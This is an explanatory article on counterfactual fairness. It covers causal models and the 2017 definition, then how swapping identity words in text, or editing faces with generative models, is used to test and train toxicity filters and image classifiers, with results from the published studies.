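# Counterfactual fairness methods for text and image models, and the causes of disparity they leave out

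## What does counterfactual fairness require?

An automated prediction about a person is counterfactually fair if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group, such as another race or the other sex. Researchers first applied this idea to tables of data about students, drivers and borrowers, and later to systems that read text, classify images or write prose.

Websites use toxicity filters to estimate how likely a comment is to drive other people out of a discussion. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Perot and colleagues, 2018) describes a filter that rated "Some people are gay" 98% likely to be toxic and "Some people are straight" only 2%, although the sentences differ in just one word.

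The protected attribute here is sexual orientation. A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as sex, race or religion, on which unequal treatment is suspect. Someone has to choose which characteristics count before any mathematics starts, and that choice is a value judgement. Comparing a person with the same person of another race is much harder than comparing two sentences that differ in one word, because race may have affected where the person grew up, which school they went to and what they earn. Someone has to decide which of those facts would also have been different, and the formal definition uses a causal model to specify this.

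### Causal models

A structural causal model is a set of equations, one for each observed variable. Each equation gives the variable's value in terms of its causes and unobserved background factors. The model can also be drawn as a graph, with an arrow from each cause to its effect. A variable's descendants are all the variables that can be reached from it by following the arrows forward. An intervention replaces a variable's equation with a fixed value and leaves the other equations unchanged. In a randomised trial, the experimenter intervenes physically by setting the treatment, so patients' own reasons for choosing a treatment no longer affect which one they get.

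A mediator is a variable that the protected attribute affects and that in turn affects the outcome. In the usual example, graduate admission at Berkeley in 1973, the mediator is the applicant's choice of department. Berkeley admitted about 44.3% of the men who applied and 34.6% of the women. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (Loftus, Russell and colleagues, 2018) recounts that each department admitted men and women at roughly the same rate, but more of the women applied to the most selective departments.

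A confounder also affects the outcome and is associated with the protected attribute, but the attribute does not cause it. Suppose one ethnic group in a city is younger than another. Ethnicity does not cause the age difference, but age affects income, so the difference in income between the groups partly reflects age. Plečko and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, built a template that only requires an analyst to sort variables into confounders and mediators, without specifying every causal link among them. *PopResume* (2026), an audit of automated résumé screeners, uses the same template.

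### Computing a counterfactual

Given the equations, one can work out what would have been true of a particular person in three steps, which go by the names abduction, action and prediction. Valério, Zerva and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*, illustrate them with a tax authority that estimates from people's income how likely they are to have committed fraud, a scenario modelled on the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. Let N be 1 for a local and 0 for an immigrant, and let I be income on a scale from 0 to 1. The model has two equations:

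N = U₁

I = 0.5 + 0.2N + U₂

U₁ and U₂ are background factors, and 0.2 is the income advantage of being local. Bob is a local with an income of 0.9.

Abduction means inferring Bob's background factors from the facts about him. Since 0.9 = 0.5 + 0.2 + U₂, his U₂ is 0.2. Action is the intervention, which sets N to 0. Prediction then computes his income from the same equation, with U₂ kept at 0.2. Bob would have earned 0.5 + 0 + 0.2 = 0.7 if he had been an immigrant.

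Bob should therefore be compared with an immigrant whose income is 0.7, not 0.9. If the authority's classifier gives Bob a 0.2 probability of fraud, it must give a similar probability to the counterfactual Bob. A classifier that uses only income, with no access to nationality, can fail this test by rating people with lower incomes as riskier. The prediction must stay about the same even though changing the attribute also changes everything it causes.

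Bob's record determines U₂ exactly, but in most models a record only narrows down the background factors, so abduction yields a probability distribution over them.

### The definition of 2017

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, turned this procedure into a criterion. Write A for the protected attribute, X for everything else observed about the person, U for the background factors and Ŷ for the prediction. In the slightly lighter notation that the same four researchers adopted a year later, a predictor is counterfactually fair if

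P(Ŷ(a, U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(a′, U) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every person, every possible prediction y and every other value a′ that the attribute could take. The part after the bar describes the actual person, who belongs to group a and has the record x. It is identical on both sides because both sides concern the same individual. On the left is the chance of prediction y for the person as they are, and on the right the chance of y once the attribute is a′ and its effects have worked their way through the equations. The record x does not stay fixed on the right-hand side. It serves there only as evidence about U.

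A predictor can meet the criterion by using only inputs that the attribute does not affect, called non-descendants of the attribute. A non-descendant keeps its value when the attribute changes, because neither the attribute nor any of its descendants appears in the equation that determines that value. The predictor therefore receives the same inputs in the actual and counterfactual worlds and makes the same prediction in both.

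Background factors count as non-descendants, so a fair score can use them. Nationality affects every variable the tax authority observes, but the authority can compute U₂ = I − 0.5 − 0.2N for everybody and base its score on that. Bob's U₂ is 0.2 in both the actual and the counterfactual world.

Notice that the authority needs to know N to do this. A fair predictor may have to use the protected attribute, and leaving the attribute out (a policy known as fairness through unawareness) can make matters worse. Kusner and colleagues show this with a car insurer. In their story aggressive drivers cause more accidents and also prefer red cars, while members of one race prefer red cars for reasons unconnected with driving. Let U be aggressiveness, A race, X the preference for red cars and Y the accident rate, with

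X = αA + βU and Y = γU.

An insurer that predicts accidents from X alone charges members of that race more, although they have no more accidents than anyone else. If the insurer instead fits a linear regression on both X and A, the prediction is Ŷ = (γ/β)X − (αγ/β)A. Substituting X = αA + βU cancels the terms in A and leaves Ŷ = γU. Including race in the regression therefore removes the effect of race on the choice of car from the prediction. This works only because race has no effect on accidents in the model. If Y also contained a term ηA, the regression would reproduce it, and the prediction would no longer be fair.

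Counterfactual fairness also allows two people with identical records to receive different scores. For example, a local and an immigrant who both earn 0.9 have U₂ values of 0.2 and 0.4, so a predictor based on U₂ rates them differently. The criterion compares each person with their own counterfactual and does not require equal scores for different people with the same record.

Silva (2024), one of the four who proposed the definition, defends this feature in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*. Silva considers two applicants with the same grades, one of whom earned them despite a severe disability. That applicant would presumably have done better without the disability, and a counterfactually fair predictor can give credit for this. Silva takes another objection more seriously. The disability will still make life hard after admission, so the applicant's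 real chance of graduating may be lower whatever the prediction, and admission may not benefit them. Silva replies that institutions should carry more of the burden of failure, for example through public funds or easier transfers between programmes. That seems reasonable, but a constraint on a predictor cannot bring it about.

### The law school example

Kusner and colleagues tried the definition on a survey of 21,790 students at 163 American law schools. The task was to predict a student's first-year average grade from race, sex, college grades and score on the LSAT, the law school entrance exam. They distinguished three levels of assumption, each stronger than the last.

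Level 1 uses only observed variables that are not descendants of the protected attributes. It requires little causal knowledge, but it left no usable variables here because the researchers believed that race and sex affect both college grades and LSAT scores.

Level 2 postulates an unobserved variable, which the researchers called "knowledge". They assumed that knowledge is independent of race and sex, and that all three directly influence college grades, LSAT score and first-year average. They estimated each student's knowledge from the observed data, then predicted the first-year average using only that estimate.

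Level 3 assumes a full set of equations in which each score is the sum of a part due to race and sex and a remainder. The researchers predicted college grades and LSAT scores from race and sex, subtracted these predictions from each student's actual grades and scores, and used the remainders to predict the first-year average.

The table gives the root mean squared error on students held out from training. It measures the typical size of a prediction error, so lower is better.

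| Predictor | Inputs | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Full | all features, including race and sex | 0.873 |
| Unaware | race and sex omitted | 0.894 |
| Fair, level 2 | estimated knowledge | 0.929 |
| Fair, level 3 | remainders of grades and LSAT score | 0.918 |

The fair predictors have roughly 5 to 6% more error here than the full model. Kusner and colleagues held that race and sex also bias the target, the first-year average. If they are right, some of the lost accuracy was accuracy in reproducing that bias.

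They also checked whether the two ordinary predictors violated the criterion. They assumed the level 2 model was true, used it to generate students with their actual race and sex and again with a different race or sex, and compared the predictions. Changing race shifted the full model's predictions and, to a lesser extent, the unaware model's. Changing sex barely affected either, because the fitted level 2 model contained only a weak link from sex to grades and LSAT scores.

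Kim and Kim (2025), in *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Machine Learning Models on Educational Datasets*, reran the case on a version of the data with 20,798 students. The distance between the predictions for different groups was 1.034 with all features, 0.469 with race and sex omitted, and 0.129 for the level 2 predictor. This ordering matches the earlier result. But the measure compares whole groups, so it cannot confirm that any single student's prediction would have stayed the same.

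### What no experiment can check

All of these results depend on the causal model. Kusner and colleagues, who proposed the definition, warn that structural equations are "in general unfalsifiable", even for a researcher who could run experiments on every variable.

Pass rates alone cannot show whether a person's exam result depends on their group, as an example adapted from Loftus and colleagues illustrates. In one possible world, a coin toss settles each person's result, regardless of group. In another, everyone's result depends on their group, with half the people passing only as members of group 0 and the other half only as members of group 1. Both worlds would produce a pass rate of one half in each group, even if an experimenter assigned people to groups at random. Telling the worlds apart would require observing the same person in both groups at once.

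The graph is also open to dispute. *FairPFN* (2025), which presents a model for making fair predictions from tabular data, uses the law school survey but adds two arrows to the graph, one from college grades to LSAT score and one from LSAT score to first-year average. Both are plausible because each runs from an earlier result to a later one. But Valério and colleagues point out that a different graph or different equations can change the counterfactual values, and with them an audit's verdict. They also note that ten variables allow about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ possible graphs. Kusner and colleagues recommend treating the untestable parts of a model as conjectures, to be revised when someone measures what was previously hidden. This is sensible, but it means that an auditor's finding of fairness depends on the assumed causal model being right.

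### Two group measures

Much fairness research compares groups directly, without a causal model. Demographic parity holds when each prediction is equally common in every group. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) introduced equalized odds, which holds when, for each true label, error rates are the same in every group.

These conditions are attractive because anyone with the predictions, the group memberships and (for equalized odds) the true labels can check them. But each has a weakness. Hardt and colleagues object that a lender could satisfy demographic parity by accepting qualified applicants from one group and unqualified applicants from the other, as long as it accepted the same percentage of each group. Equalized odds assumes the labels are correct, and Loftus and colleagues observe that it can preserve an existing bias if, for instance,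 police are quicker to record parole violations by minorities.

The relationship between counterfactual fairness and demographic parity is disputed. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, claimed that the two are practically equivalent. Silva denies that either implies the other in general, and the examples above support this. A predictor that uses only age is counterfactually fair with respect to ethnicity, because ethnicity does not cause age, but its prediction rates differ between an older and a younger ethnic group. In the examination example, where everybody's result depends on their group, a predictor that repeats the result satisfies demographic parity because half of each group passes, but it would treat every person differently had they belonged to the other group.

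Under narrower assumptions, counterfactual fairness is equivalent to a form of demographic parity. In *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport*, Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues (2026) study a setting like level 2 of the law school example, in which ability is independent of the protected attribute and can be recovered from the observed data. In that setting, counterfactual fairness means demographic parity within each level of ability, which is stricter than parity overall. The equivalence still rests on a causal assumption, because it depends on having the right measure of ability.

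### From equations to swapped words

Researchers can propose an equation for each of the few columns in a table about law students, but nobody has equations for how a person's religion or sex shapes every sentence they write or every pixel of their portrait. Studies of text and images therefore usually replace the causal model with an attribute swap. They change whatever indicates the protected attribute in the input, such as a word, a name or the features of a face, and leave the rest as it was. The input and its altered copy form a counterfactual pair.

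In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) start from the 2017 formula and explicitly replace the observed record with the non-demographic content of a prompt. A template combines that content with each of two values of the attribute, giving two prompts that differ only in that value. Counterfactual invariance requires a model's output to be the same for both prompts. Many papers on text and images call this counterfactual fairness, although swapping the attribute holds fixed the things that the original definition allows to change. Garg and colleagues, who brought the idea to text classification, acknowledged that their version was "more limited than general counterfactual fairness".

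## How does swapping identity words test and train a text classifier?

The toxicity filter that rated "Some people are gay" as 98% likely to be toxic had learned from comments in which "gay" often appeared alongside abuse. Garg and colleagues wanted to measure how much a filter relies on such words, and to train it not to. They posted their study in 2018 and published it at a conference in 2019. Its results are now out of date, but researchers were still using its measure in 2025.

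### The token fairness gap

The method starts from a list of identity terms, A, containing words such as "gay", "straight" and "Muslim". For any two terms a and a′ on the list, a substitution function takes a comment x and replaces every a with a′ and every a′ with a. If the comment contains neither term, the function returns nothing. Running it for every pair of terms produces Φ(x), the set of all swapped copies of the comment. A classifier satisfies counterfactual token fairness if

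|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ε

for every comment x and every copy x′ in Φ(x). Here f(x) is the predicted probability that the comment is toxic, and ε is a tolerance that someone has to choose. (A token is a word or a piece of a word, the unit in which a language-processing system reads text.)

Few classifiers meet this condition for a small ε, so Garg and colleagues measured how far a classifier falls short of it. The counterfactual token fairness gap of a comment is the average of |f(x) − f(x′)| over all its swapped copies. Their unmodified filter gave "Some people are straight" a score of 0.02. Replacing "straight" with "gay", "Jewish" and "Muslim" gave scores of 0.98, 0.28 and 0.46, which differ from the original by 0.96, 0.26 and 0.44. If the list held only these four words, the gap for the sentence would be the mean of those differences, about 0.55. The gap for a whole dataset is the average over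 all comments that contain a listed term.

### Blindness, augmentation and logit pairing

Garg and colleagues compared three ways of shrinking the gap.

Blindness replaces every identity term with one placeholder, so the classifier can detect that a group is mentioned but not which one. "Some people are gay" and "Some people are straight" become the same input, and both scored 0.61. The gap is zero, but the filter now flags both sentences at the usual threshold of 0.5. The placeholder alone scored 0.54, presumably because comments that mention any of these groups are often toxic in the training data. Blindness also fails when sentences differ in more than the identity term. For example, "Christians go to church" and "Jews go to temple" still differ after masking.

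Counterfactual augmentation keeps the identity words in the training data and adds copies of the examples with those words swapped, each with the label of its original. If a human rater marked "Some people are gay" as non-toxic, the classifier also trains on "Some people are straight" as a non-toxic example. This is meant to weaken the correlation between the identity term and the label. After augmentation, the two sentences scored 0.82 and 0.11, so most of the difference remained.

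Counterfactual logit pairing changes the loss, the quantity that training minimises. The network first computes an unbounded number g(x), called the logit, and then converts it into a probability, f(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−g(x))). Write J for the ordinary loss, which penalises wrong predictions, and y for the true label. The new loss is

Σ J(f(x), y) + λ Σ E|g(x) − g(x′)|

where both sums run over the training comments, E is the average over a comment's swapped copies, and the weight λ sets how much equal treatment counts against accuracy. To save computation, the researchers drew one random copy of each comment instead of averaging over all of them.

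A probability of 0.98 corresponds to a logit of about 3.9, and 0.02 to about −3.9. At λ = 1 the gay/straight pair therefore adds about 7.8 to the loss. The ordinary penalty for giving a non-toxic sentence a score of 0.98 is only about 3.9, so this larger penalty strongly pushes the model toward similar scores for the two sentences. After training with λ = 5, both sentences scored 0.14. Blindness had also made their scores equal, but with this method both fall on the non-toxic side.

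### The experiment of 2018

The training data were 160,000 Wikipedia comments that human raters had labelled as toxic or non-toxic. The researchers took 50 identity terms from earlier work, used 35 in training and held out the other 15 to test whether the effect carried over to new words. They measured the gaps on a private set of comments from another forum, where identity terms were more common. They used only comments of at most ten tokens, because swaps more often make sense in short texts. Every classifier was a convolutional network, fairly small by later standards, and each figure is an average over ten training runs.

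The first two columns of figures give the token fairness gap on non-toxic comments. The last column gives the average difference in true positive rate between two identity terms, which measures how unevenly the filter catches toxic comments that mention different groups. Lower values are better throughout.

| Classifier | Gap, training terms | Gap, held-out terms | Difference in true positive rate |
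|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0.140 | 0.091 | 0.082 |
| Blindness | 0.000 | 0.090 | 0.114 |
| Augmentation | 0.127 | 0.087 | 0.083 |
| Pairing, λ = 0.05 | 0.071 | 0.078 | 0.078 |
| Pairing, λ = 1 | 0.007 | 0.084 | 0.104 |
| Pairing, λ = 5 | 0.002 | 0.076 | 0.112 |

Pairing nearly eliminated the gap for the 35 training terms. Augmentation barely helped, and on a separate set of short template sentences it widened the gap for non-toxic examples from 0.180 to 0.226.

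The held-out terms are the more informative test, and on them even the strongest pairing only reduced the gap from 0.091 to 0.076. The classifiers had mostly learned to ignore particular words. For example, "Christian" was a held-out term, and the blinded filter gave "Some people are Christian" a score of 0.16 and "Some people are Muslim" 0.61, a slightly wider difference than in the unmodified filter.

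On the Wikipedia test set, where identity terms are rarer, every method had an AUC between 0.962 and 0.964. AUC is the chance that a classifier scores a random toxic comment above a random non-toxic one. Among comments that do mention an identity, the methods that reduced the gap let more harmless comments through but caught fewer toxic ones. Pairing at λ = 5 also raised the difference in true positive rates from 0.082 to 0.112, so a filter can give almost identical scores when identity words are swapped and still catch abuse of some groups less reliably than abuse of others.

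*Replication of "Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness"*, by Zeng, Hedgecock and fellow students at Carleton College, later repeated the experiment. It replaced the private comments with Civil Comments, a public collection from online forums. The general trends were the same, but augmentation did better than in the original and pairing did worse. With a high λ, pairing reached a near-zero gap by rating most comments as non-toxic. Any filter that gives every comment the same score has a gap of zero, so the gap means little unless we also know how many toxic comments about each group the filter still catches.

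### Pairs that should get different scores

Garg and colleagues recognised a further problem with pairing. "That's so gay" is a common insult on internet forums, but "That's so straight" is not. They called a pair like this, whose sentences should get different outputs, an asymmetric counterfactual. A classifier that must score both sentences alike will either miss the insult or flag the harmless sentence. Augmentation has a similar problem, since it would add "That's so straight" to the training data labelled "toxic".

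They guessed that asymmetric pairs arise mostly from toxic comments. A comment that is toxic only because it invokes a stereotype about one group becomes harmless under most swaps, while a harmless comment usually stays harmless. So they trained a version of the classifier with the pairing penalty applied only to non-toxic comments, hoping this would not affect how it scored toxic ones.

Pairing only non-toxic comments still reduced the gap on toxic comments for the training terms from 0.241 to 0.029, not far from the 0.010 that ordinary pairing produced at the same weight. This happened because the network stores a list of numbers for each word, and pairing made these lists nearly the same for all identity terms. Once the network represents "gay" and "straight" almost identically, it can hardly separate them in any context, including toxic comments. The average cosine similarity between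 identity terms, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction, was 0.25 in the unmodified network, 0.87 after ordinary pairing at λ = 5, and 0.81 after pairing only non-toxic comments.

Among toxic comments with identity terms, the filter with λ = 5 missed 83 that the unmodified filter had caught. One of the researchers judged that 27 of these had an asymmetric counterfactual, so asymmetry accounts for about a third of the new misses. The other 56 comments would presumably be toxic whichever group they named. The filter with λ = 5 also caught 20 toxic comments that the unmodified filter had missed, and none of those had an asymmetric counterfactual.

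*Improving Counterfactual Generation for Fair Hate Speech Detection* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Omrani and colleagues, 2021) proposed a more selective remedy. A post telling Mexicans to go back to their countries is still hate speech if "Hispanics" replaces "Mexicans", but it hardly makes sense with "women". To tell such cases apart automatically, the researchers used GPT-2, an early language model, to compute how probable each version of a sentence is as a piece of English. They made the swaps from a list of 77 group terms and kept a swapped copy for pairing only if it was at least as probable as the original.

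On about 27,000 posts from the social network Gab, the probability filter preserved accuracy better than pairing only non-toxic comments. The F1 score, which combines the share of hateful posts caught with the share of flagged posts that are hateful, was 73.3 without pairing, 70.0 with non-toxic pairing and 73.3 with the filter. On neutral template sentences, the token fairness gap, here measured in logits, was 1.99 without pairing, 1.98 with non-toxic pairing and 0.87 with the filter.

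Two details weaken these good results. When annotators, who were among the researchers, had to choose the better of two swaps, they agreed with GPT-2 only 63% of the time, while guessing would give 50%. The gap also fell sharply, from 2.22 to 0.75, on a set of stereotyped sentences. The researchers count this as an improvement, but by their own argument, a swap may change the right answer in these sentences. The classifier may have merged the identity terms here too, as it did in 2018.

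### Making the swapped text

The swaps described so far simply replace one word with another. That works for "Some people are gay", but Zeng and colleagues note that it also turns "black car" into "transgender car". Much of the skill in making swaps is producing text that somebody might have written.

Gender was the first case researchers worked on in detail. *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2018) introduced the name "counterfactual data augmentation" for adding swapped copies of training examples with unchanged labels. One of the tasks studied was coreference resolution, working out which expressions in a text refer to the same person. The researchers measured how much more strongly a system linked an occupation such as "doctor" to "he" than to "she". Augmentation cut this measure by 66% in one system without reducing accuracy.

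Even in English, swapping gendered words takes more than a list of word pairs. "Her" must become "him" in "I saw her" but "his" in "her teacher", so the program needs to know the word's grammatical role. Lu and colleagues also left a gendered word unchanged if it referred to someone with a proper name, because otherwise "Queen Elizabeth" could become "King Elizabeth".

Park, Shin and Fung (2018), in *Reducing Gender Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, applied gender swaps to classifiers like those of Garg and colleagues. A classifier trained on an existing set of tweets had rated "You are a good woman" as sexist. Park and colleagues tested on 576 pairs of template sentences and measured how far each gender's false-alarm rate differed from the overall rate. In one type of network, swapping reduced this measure from 0.254 to 0.040, while AUC on the original tweets fell from 0.887 to 0.879.

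Augmentation therefore helped much more here than it did for Garg and colleagues. One possible reason is that a sentence about a man needs only one copy to balance it, whereas a sentence with one of 35 identity terms needs 34. Zeng and colleagues added all 34 and got a smaller gap than when they added a single copy at random.

#### Names

Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues (2019) pointed out a problem with leaving named people out of the swap in *It's All in the Name*. If a text about Tom continues "He is a successful and powerful executive", and the program duplicates the text without changing "he", the training data link "he" with "executive" twice.

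They addressed this problem by swapping names as well. From US Social Security records they took the 2,500 most frequent first names of each gender and matched every male name with a female one of similar frequency that is about as specific to its gender. Pairing John with Taylor, a name used by both men and women, would often leave the gender unclear, and pairing the very common James with the rare Sybil would make Sybil appear mostly in male contexts. The matching ignores that a first name can also hint at age or ethnicity.

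Hall Maudslay and colleagues also stopped adding swapped copies to the corpus, because duplication makes nearly every word appear an even number of times, which never happens in natural text. Instead, they gave each document a 50% chance of being swapped and kept only one version. They tested the combination on word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words. After treatment, a measure of how much words with a strong gender association cluster by gender fell by 49% on average.

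#### Grammar

In many languages, changing a noun's gender forces other words to change too. The Spanish for "the skilled engineer" is "el ingeniero experto" for a man and "la ingeniera experta" for a woman. *Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Mitigating Gender Stereotypes in Languages with Rich Morphology* (Zmigrod, Mielke and colleagues, 2019) describes a program that makes these changes. It analyses the grammar of the sentence, changes the gender of one noun, works out which other words must now agree with it, and generates the new forms. To work out the agreement, it uses a statistical model that scores how well the grammatical features of connected words fit together.

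The program produced the right word forms 90% of the time in Spanish and 87% in Hebrew. It had trouble with sentences like "él es un ingeniero y escritor" (he is an engineer and a writer), where it had no way to detect that both nouns refer to one person. Across four languages, training on the rewritten sentences reduced a measure of gender stereotyping in language models by a factor of 2.5 on average.

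#### Longer lists

The classifiers of 2018 learned little about terms outside the training list, so an obvious step is to lengthen the list. In *Fairness for Text Classification Tasks with Identity Information Data Augmentation Methods* (2022), Wadhwa, Bhambhani and colleagues at LinkedIn started with ten known pairs, such as man–woman. For each word in a pair, they looked up the ten most similar words in a set of word embeddings, then formed all possible combinations. They kept a combination if the two words had enough neighbours in common. Their examples of possible pairs include father–mother, but also guy–wife and black–american, and swapping the words in either of the last two would change more than one attribute of a sentence.

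Training with the longer list reduced the gap. On toxic and non-toxic Wikipedia comments together, it fell from 0.0084 to 0.0008 with the strongest form of pairing, compared with 0.0057 when only the ten original pairs were used. Wadhwa and colleagues correctly conclude that their methods do not harm overall accuracy, but the share of toxic comments that the classifier caught dropped from 83% to 73%. This loss has little effect on overall accuracy because non-toxic comments are far more common in the data. The team also measured the gap with the same expanded list used in training, so the result does not show whether the classifier handles new terms better.

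### From word lists to rewriting

A person rewriting a sentence can change everything that needs to change. *Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP* (2022) presents 98,583 pairs of original texts and human rewrites, covering gender, race or ethnicity, and age. *Model-based Counterfactual Generator for Gender Bias Mitigation* (2023) proposed replacing the dictionary with a trained generator. By 2025, researchers could ask a general-purpose language model for the rewrite.

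Bauer, Kaushal and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection*, compared four old and new ways of swapping identity words in Dutch social media posts: a dictionary sorted by type of group and part of speech, the GPT-2 probability filter, a language model choosing from a fixed list of 85 terms, and a language model choosing freely. The probability filter often broke Dutch grammar and let through the phrase "coming out as young". The language models wrote better Dutch, but their counterfactuals were not always better. One treated the idiom "iemand zwart maken" (literally "to make someone black", meaning to discredit them) as a reference to skin colour and changed "black" to "white". The model choosing freely replaced a football club's colours with levels of education.

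Training on the better prose did not produce a fairer classifier. Bauer and colleagues retrained a Dutch classifier on each set and tested it on short templates such as "hug" or "destroy" followed by a group term.

| Training data | Gap, toxic templates | Gap, non-toxic templates | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original posts | 0.11 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Dictionary | 0.28 | 0.003 | 0.14 |
| Probability filter | 0.20 | 0.001 | 0.10 |
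| Language model, fixed list | 0.32 | 0.001 | 0.16 |
| Language model, free choice | 0.26 | 0.011 | 0.13 |

The probability filter gave the lowest average, though its sentences were often ungrammatical. Every method also widened the gap on toxic templates. Asymmetric counterfactuals do not justify the wider gap, because "destroy" is hostile whichever group comes after it. The researchers suspect noise from unrealistic swaps but have not established the cause.

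Simple pronoun swapping also performed well in *LLM-Guided Synthetic Augmentation (LGSA) for Mitigating Bias in AI Systems* (2025). It reduced a classifier's difference in accuracy between male and female examples from 7.2 to 0.7 percentage points, although overall accuracy dipped to 95.6%. Paraphrases from a language model reduced the difference to 1.9 points. Word lists also remain in use. *FairLangProc* (2025), a software package for fairness in language processing, augments data using a dictionary of word pairs that the user supplies.

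The most detailed check of swap quality used text for training language models. Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation*, had GPT-4.1 draft the word lists and then removed unsuitable entries by hand, such as "manager" as a male word and "European" as a Christian one. They compared random replacement from the cleaned lists with a careful version, which skips sentences with political or historical content, usually has a language model pick the substitute, and has a language model check the result. One person judged a sample of 100 sentences, counting a decision as correct if the swap was sound or if the program rightly left the sentence unchanged.

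| Attribute | Correct, plain lists | Correct, careful version | Sentences changed, plain lists | Sentences changed, careful version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 40% | 77% | 38% | 16% |
| Age | 23% | 78% | 34% | 2% |
| Religion | 6% | 46% | 30% | 6% |

Plain swapping of religious terms in real text was almost always wrong. Görge and colleagues explain that writers often use "he" and "she" in sentences that have nothing to do with gender, but rarely mention a religion or an age unless it matters to the topic. So "The engineer said she would review the code" still makes sense after a swap, while most sentences about a mosque do not. The careful version avoids these errors by changing very little, and for age and religion it left the imbalance between groups in the data nearly as large as before. Clean swaps also do not guarantee a better model. When the researchers fine-tuned language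 models on the text treated for gender, scores on bias benchmarks did not consistently improve.

In all these methods, the rewriter is supposed to change whatever signals the attribute and as little else as possible. *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026) includes a procedure that changes more. It gives an 8-billion-parameter language model a person's record and the changed attribute, and the model generates new values for any features the change would have affected. The score is still the average absolute difference between the two predictions, but the comparison is closer to the 2017 definition, in which a different attribute can also mean a different income. The prompt contains no causal rules, so the new values depend on what the language model learned in training, and an auditor who doubts them has no equations to check.

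## How are altered images used to test an image classifier?

Changing "he" to "she" in a text takes one substitution, but sex and race show in many details of a photograph at once, including the jaw, skin and hair. A generative model therefore has to redraw the picture. Because the model learns from photographs in which attributes occur together, it may change more than the researcher wanted, for instance by adding make-up when asked for a younger face. Researchers call this entanglement. If the classifier then gives a different answer, it is unclear which change caused it.

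### A direction for each attribute

*Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias* (Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2019) tests a classifier that detects smiles. Hair colour or a beard should not affect its output. The test uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which two networks train against each other. The generator turns a list of random numbers, called the latent code, into an image, and the discriminator learns to distinguish generated images from real ones. This GAN was trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with labels for 40 attributes such as "Young" and "Heavy_Makeup".

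To change an attribute, the researchers had to find the direction in which to move the code. Another network estimated the codes of 800 photographs with the attribute and 800 without it, and a linear classifier found the flat boundary that best separated the two sets. The attribute vector d has length 1 and is perpendicular to that boundary. If G(z) is the face drawn from code z, then G(z + λd) is roughly the same face with more of the attribute when λ is positive and less when it is negative.

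The score sensitivity of a classifier f is

S = E[f(G(z + d)) − f(G(z))]

where E is the average over randomly drawn codes. Increases and decreases cancel out in this average, so Denton and colleagues also counted separately how often the verdict flipped from "smiling" to "not smiling" and the reverse. Several attributes shifted the smile score, roughly in proportion to λ. The shifts were larger for faces that had scored between 0.3 and 0.7 to begin with. In the faces the researchers inspected, the mouth looked nearly the same before and after, even when the verdict flipped.

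On ordinary test photographs, the classifier wrongly reported a smile on 19.0% of unsmiling faces with heavy make-up and 12.3% of those without. This comparison cannot separate the effect of make-up from other differences between the two groups. Moving the code along the make-up vector was meant to isolate that effect, but it sometimes also changed the length of the hair or removed a beard. To limit such side effects, the researchers balanced smiling and sex between the two sets of photographs from which they computed each vector. This kept the expression stable, but the make-up vector still changed hair. They also warned that their latent space "contains no model of causation" (some other image generators are built on a causal graph). If hair changes colour along the "Young" vector, this only means that hair colour and youth are correlated in the photographs.

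Denton and colleagues chose not to edit the attribute "Male". Moving along its vector would only change features that people commonly read as signs of gender, and the vector was learned from a narrow range of celebrities. They also feared that publishing such images would reinforce the idea that men and women should look a certain way. They recommended editing observable features instead.

McDuff, Ma and colleagues (2019) varied sex and race in *Characterizing Bias in Classifiers using Generative Models*. They trained a GAN that takes both as inputs and used it to search for faces on which commercial classifiers fail. They pointed out that such a GAN may produce a man's face when the input specifies a woman, so its errors need checking first.

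### An attribute dial

Joo and Kärkkäinen (2020), in *Gender Slopes*, tried to separate the attribute from everything else during training. An encoder E compresses a face x into a code, and a decoder D redraws the face from that code and a number a that represents the attribute. Training requires D(E(x), a) ≈ x. A second network learns to predict the attribute from the code alone, while the encoder learns to produce codes that make this prediction fail. The decoder then has to rely on a for the attribute, so adjusting a changes the attribute in the redrawn face.

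The training photographs cover settings from −1 to 1, and 0 gives a gender-neutral face. Joo and Kärkkäinen varied the setting from −2 to 2, which exaggerates the attribute beyond anything in the training data. They made seven evenly spaced versions of each face for gender, but only five for race to save money.

The researchers took two more precautions against entanglement. They gave smiling and age separate controls, which they held fixed while adjusting the main one. They also pasted only the facial skin back into the original photograph, so the hair, clothes and background could not change. This makes the comparison cleaner, but a man's face redrawn as a woman's keeps his haircut and suit.

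The photographs came from web searches for 129 occupations. Joo and Kärkkäinen submitted the altered versions to four commercial image-labelling services. For each label, they computed the share of images that received it at each setting of the dial, divided this by the share at the neutral setting, and fitted a straight line to the results. The slope measures the service's sensitivity to the dial setting. For example, if a service labels 10% of the neutral faces "engineer" and the slope is 0.1, each unit on the dial towards masculine adds about one percentage point to that share.

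| Service | Label more frequent on feminine faces | Slope | Label more frequent on masculine faces | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | nurse | −0.031 | attorney | 0.113 |
| Google | fashion model | −0.262 | engineer | 0.038 |
| IBM | television reporter | −0.155 | scientist | 0.254 |
| Clarifai | receptionist | −0.268 | surgeon | 0.087 |

The services were generally less sensitive to race than to gender. 68 of their labels shifted with gender and 36 with race, counting only statistically significant slopes steeper than 0.03. None of the 36 were Amazon's, but Clarifai applied "physician" and "skillful" more often to faces edited to look white. The difference between gender and race may also be partly due to the method, since changing only the facial skin may not be equally convincing for both.

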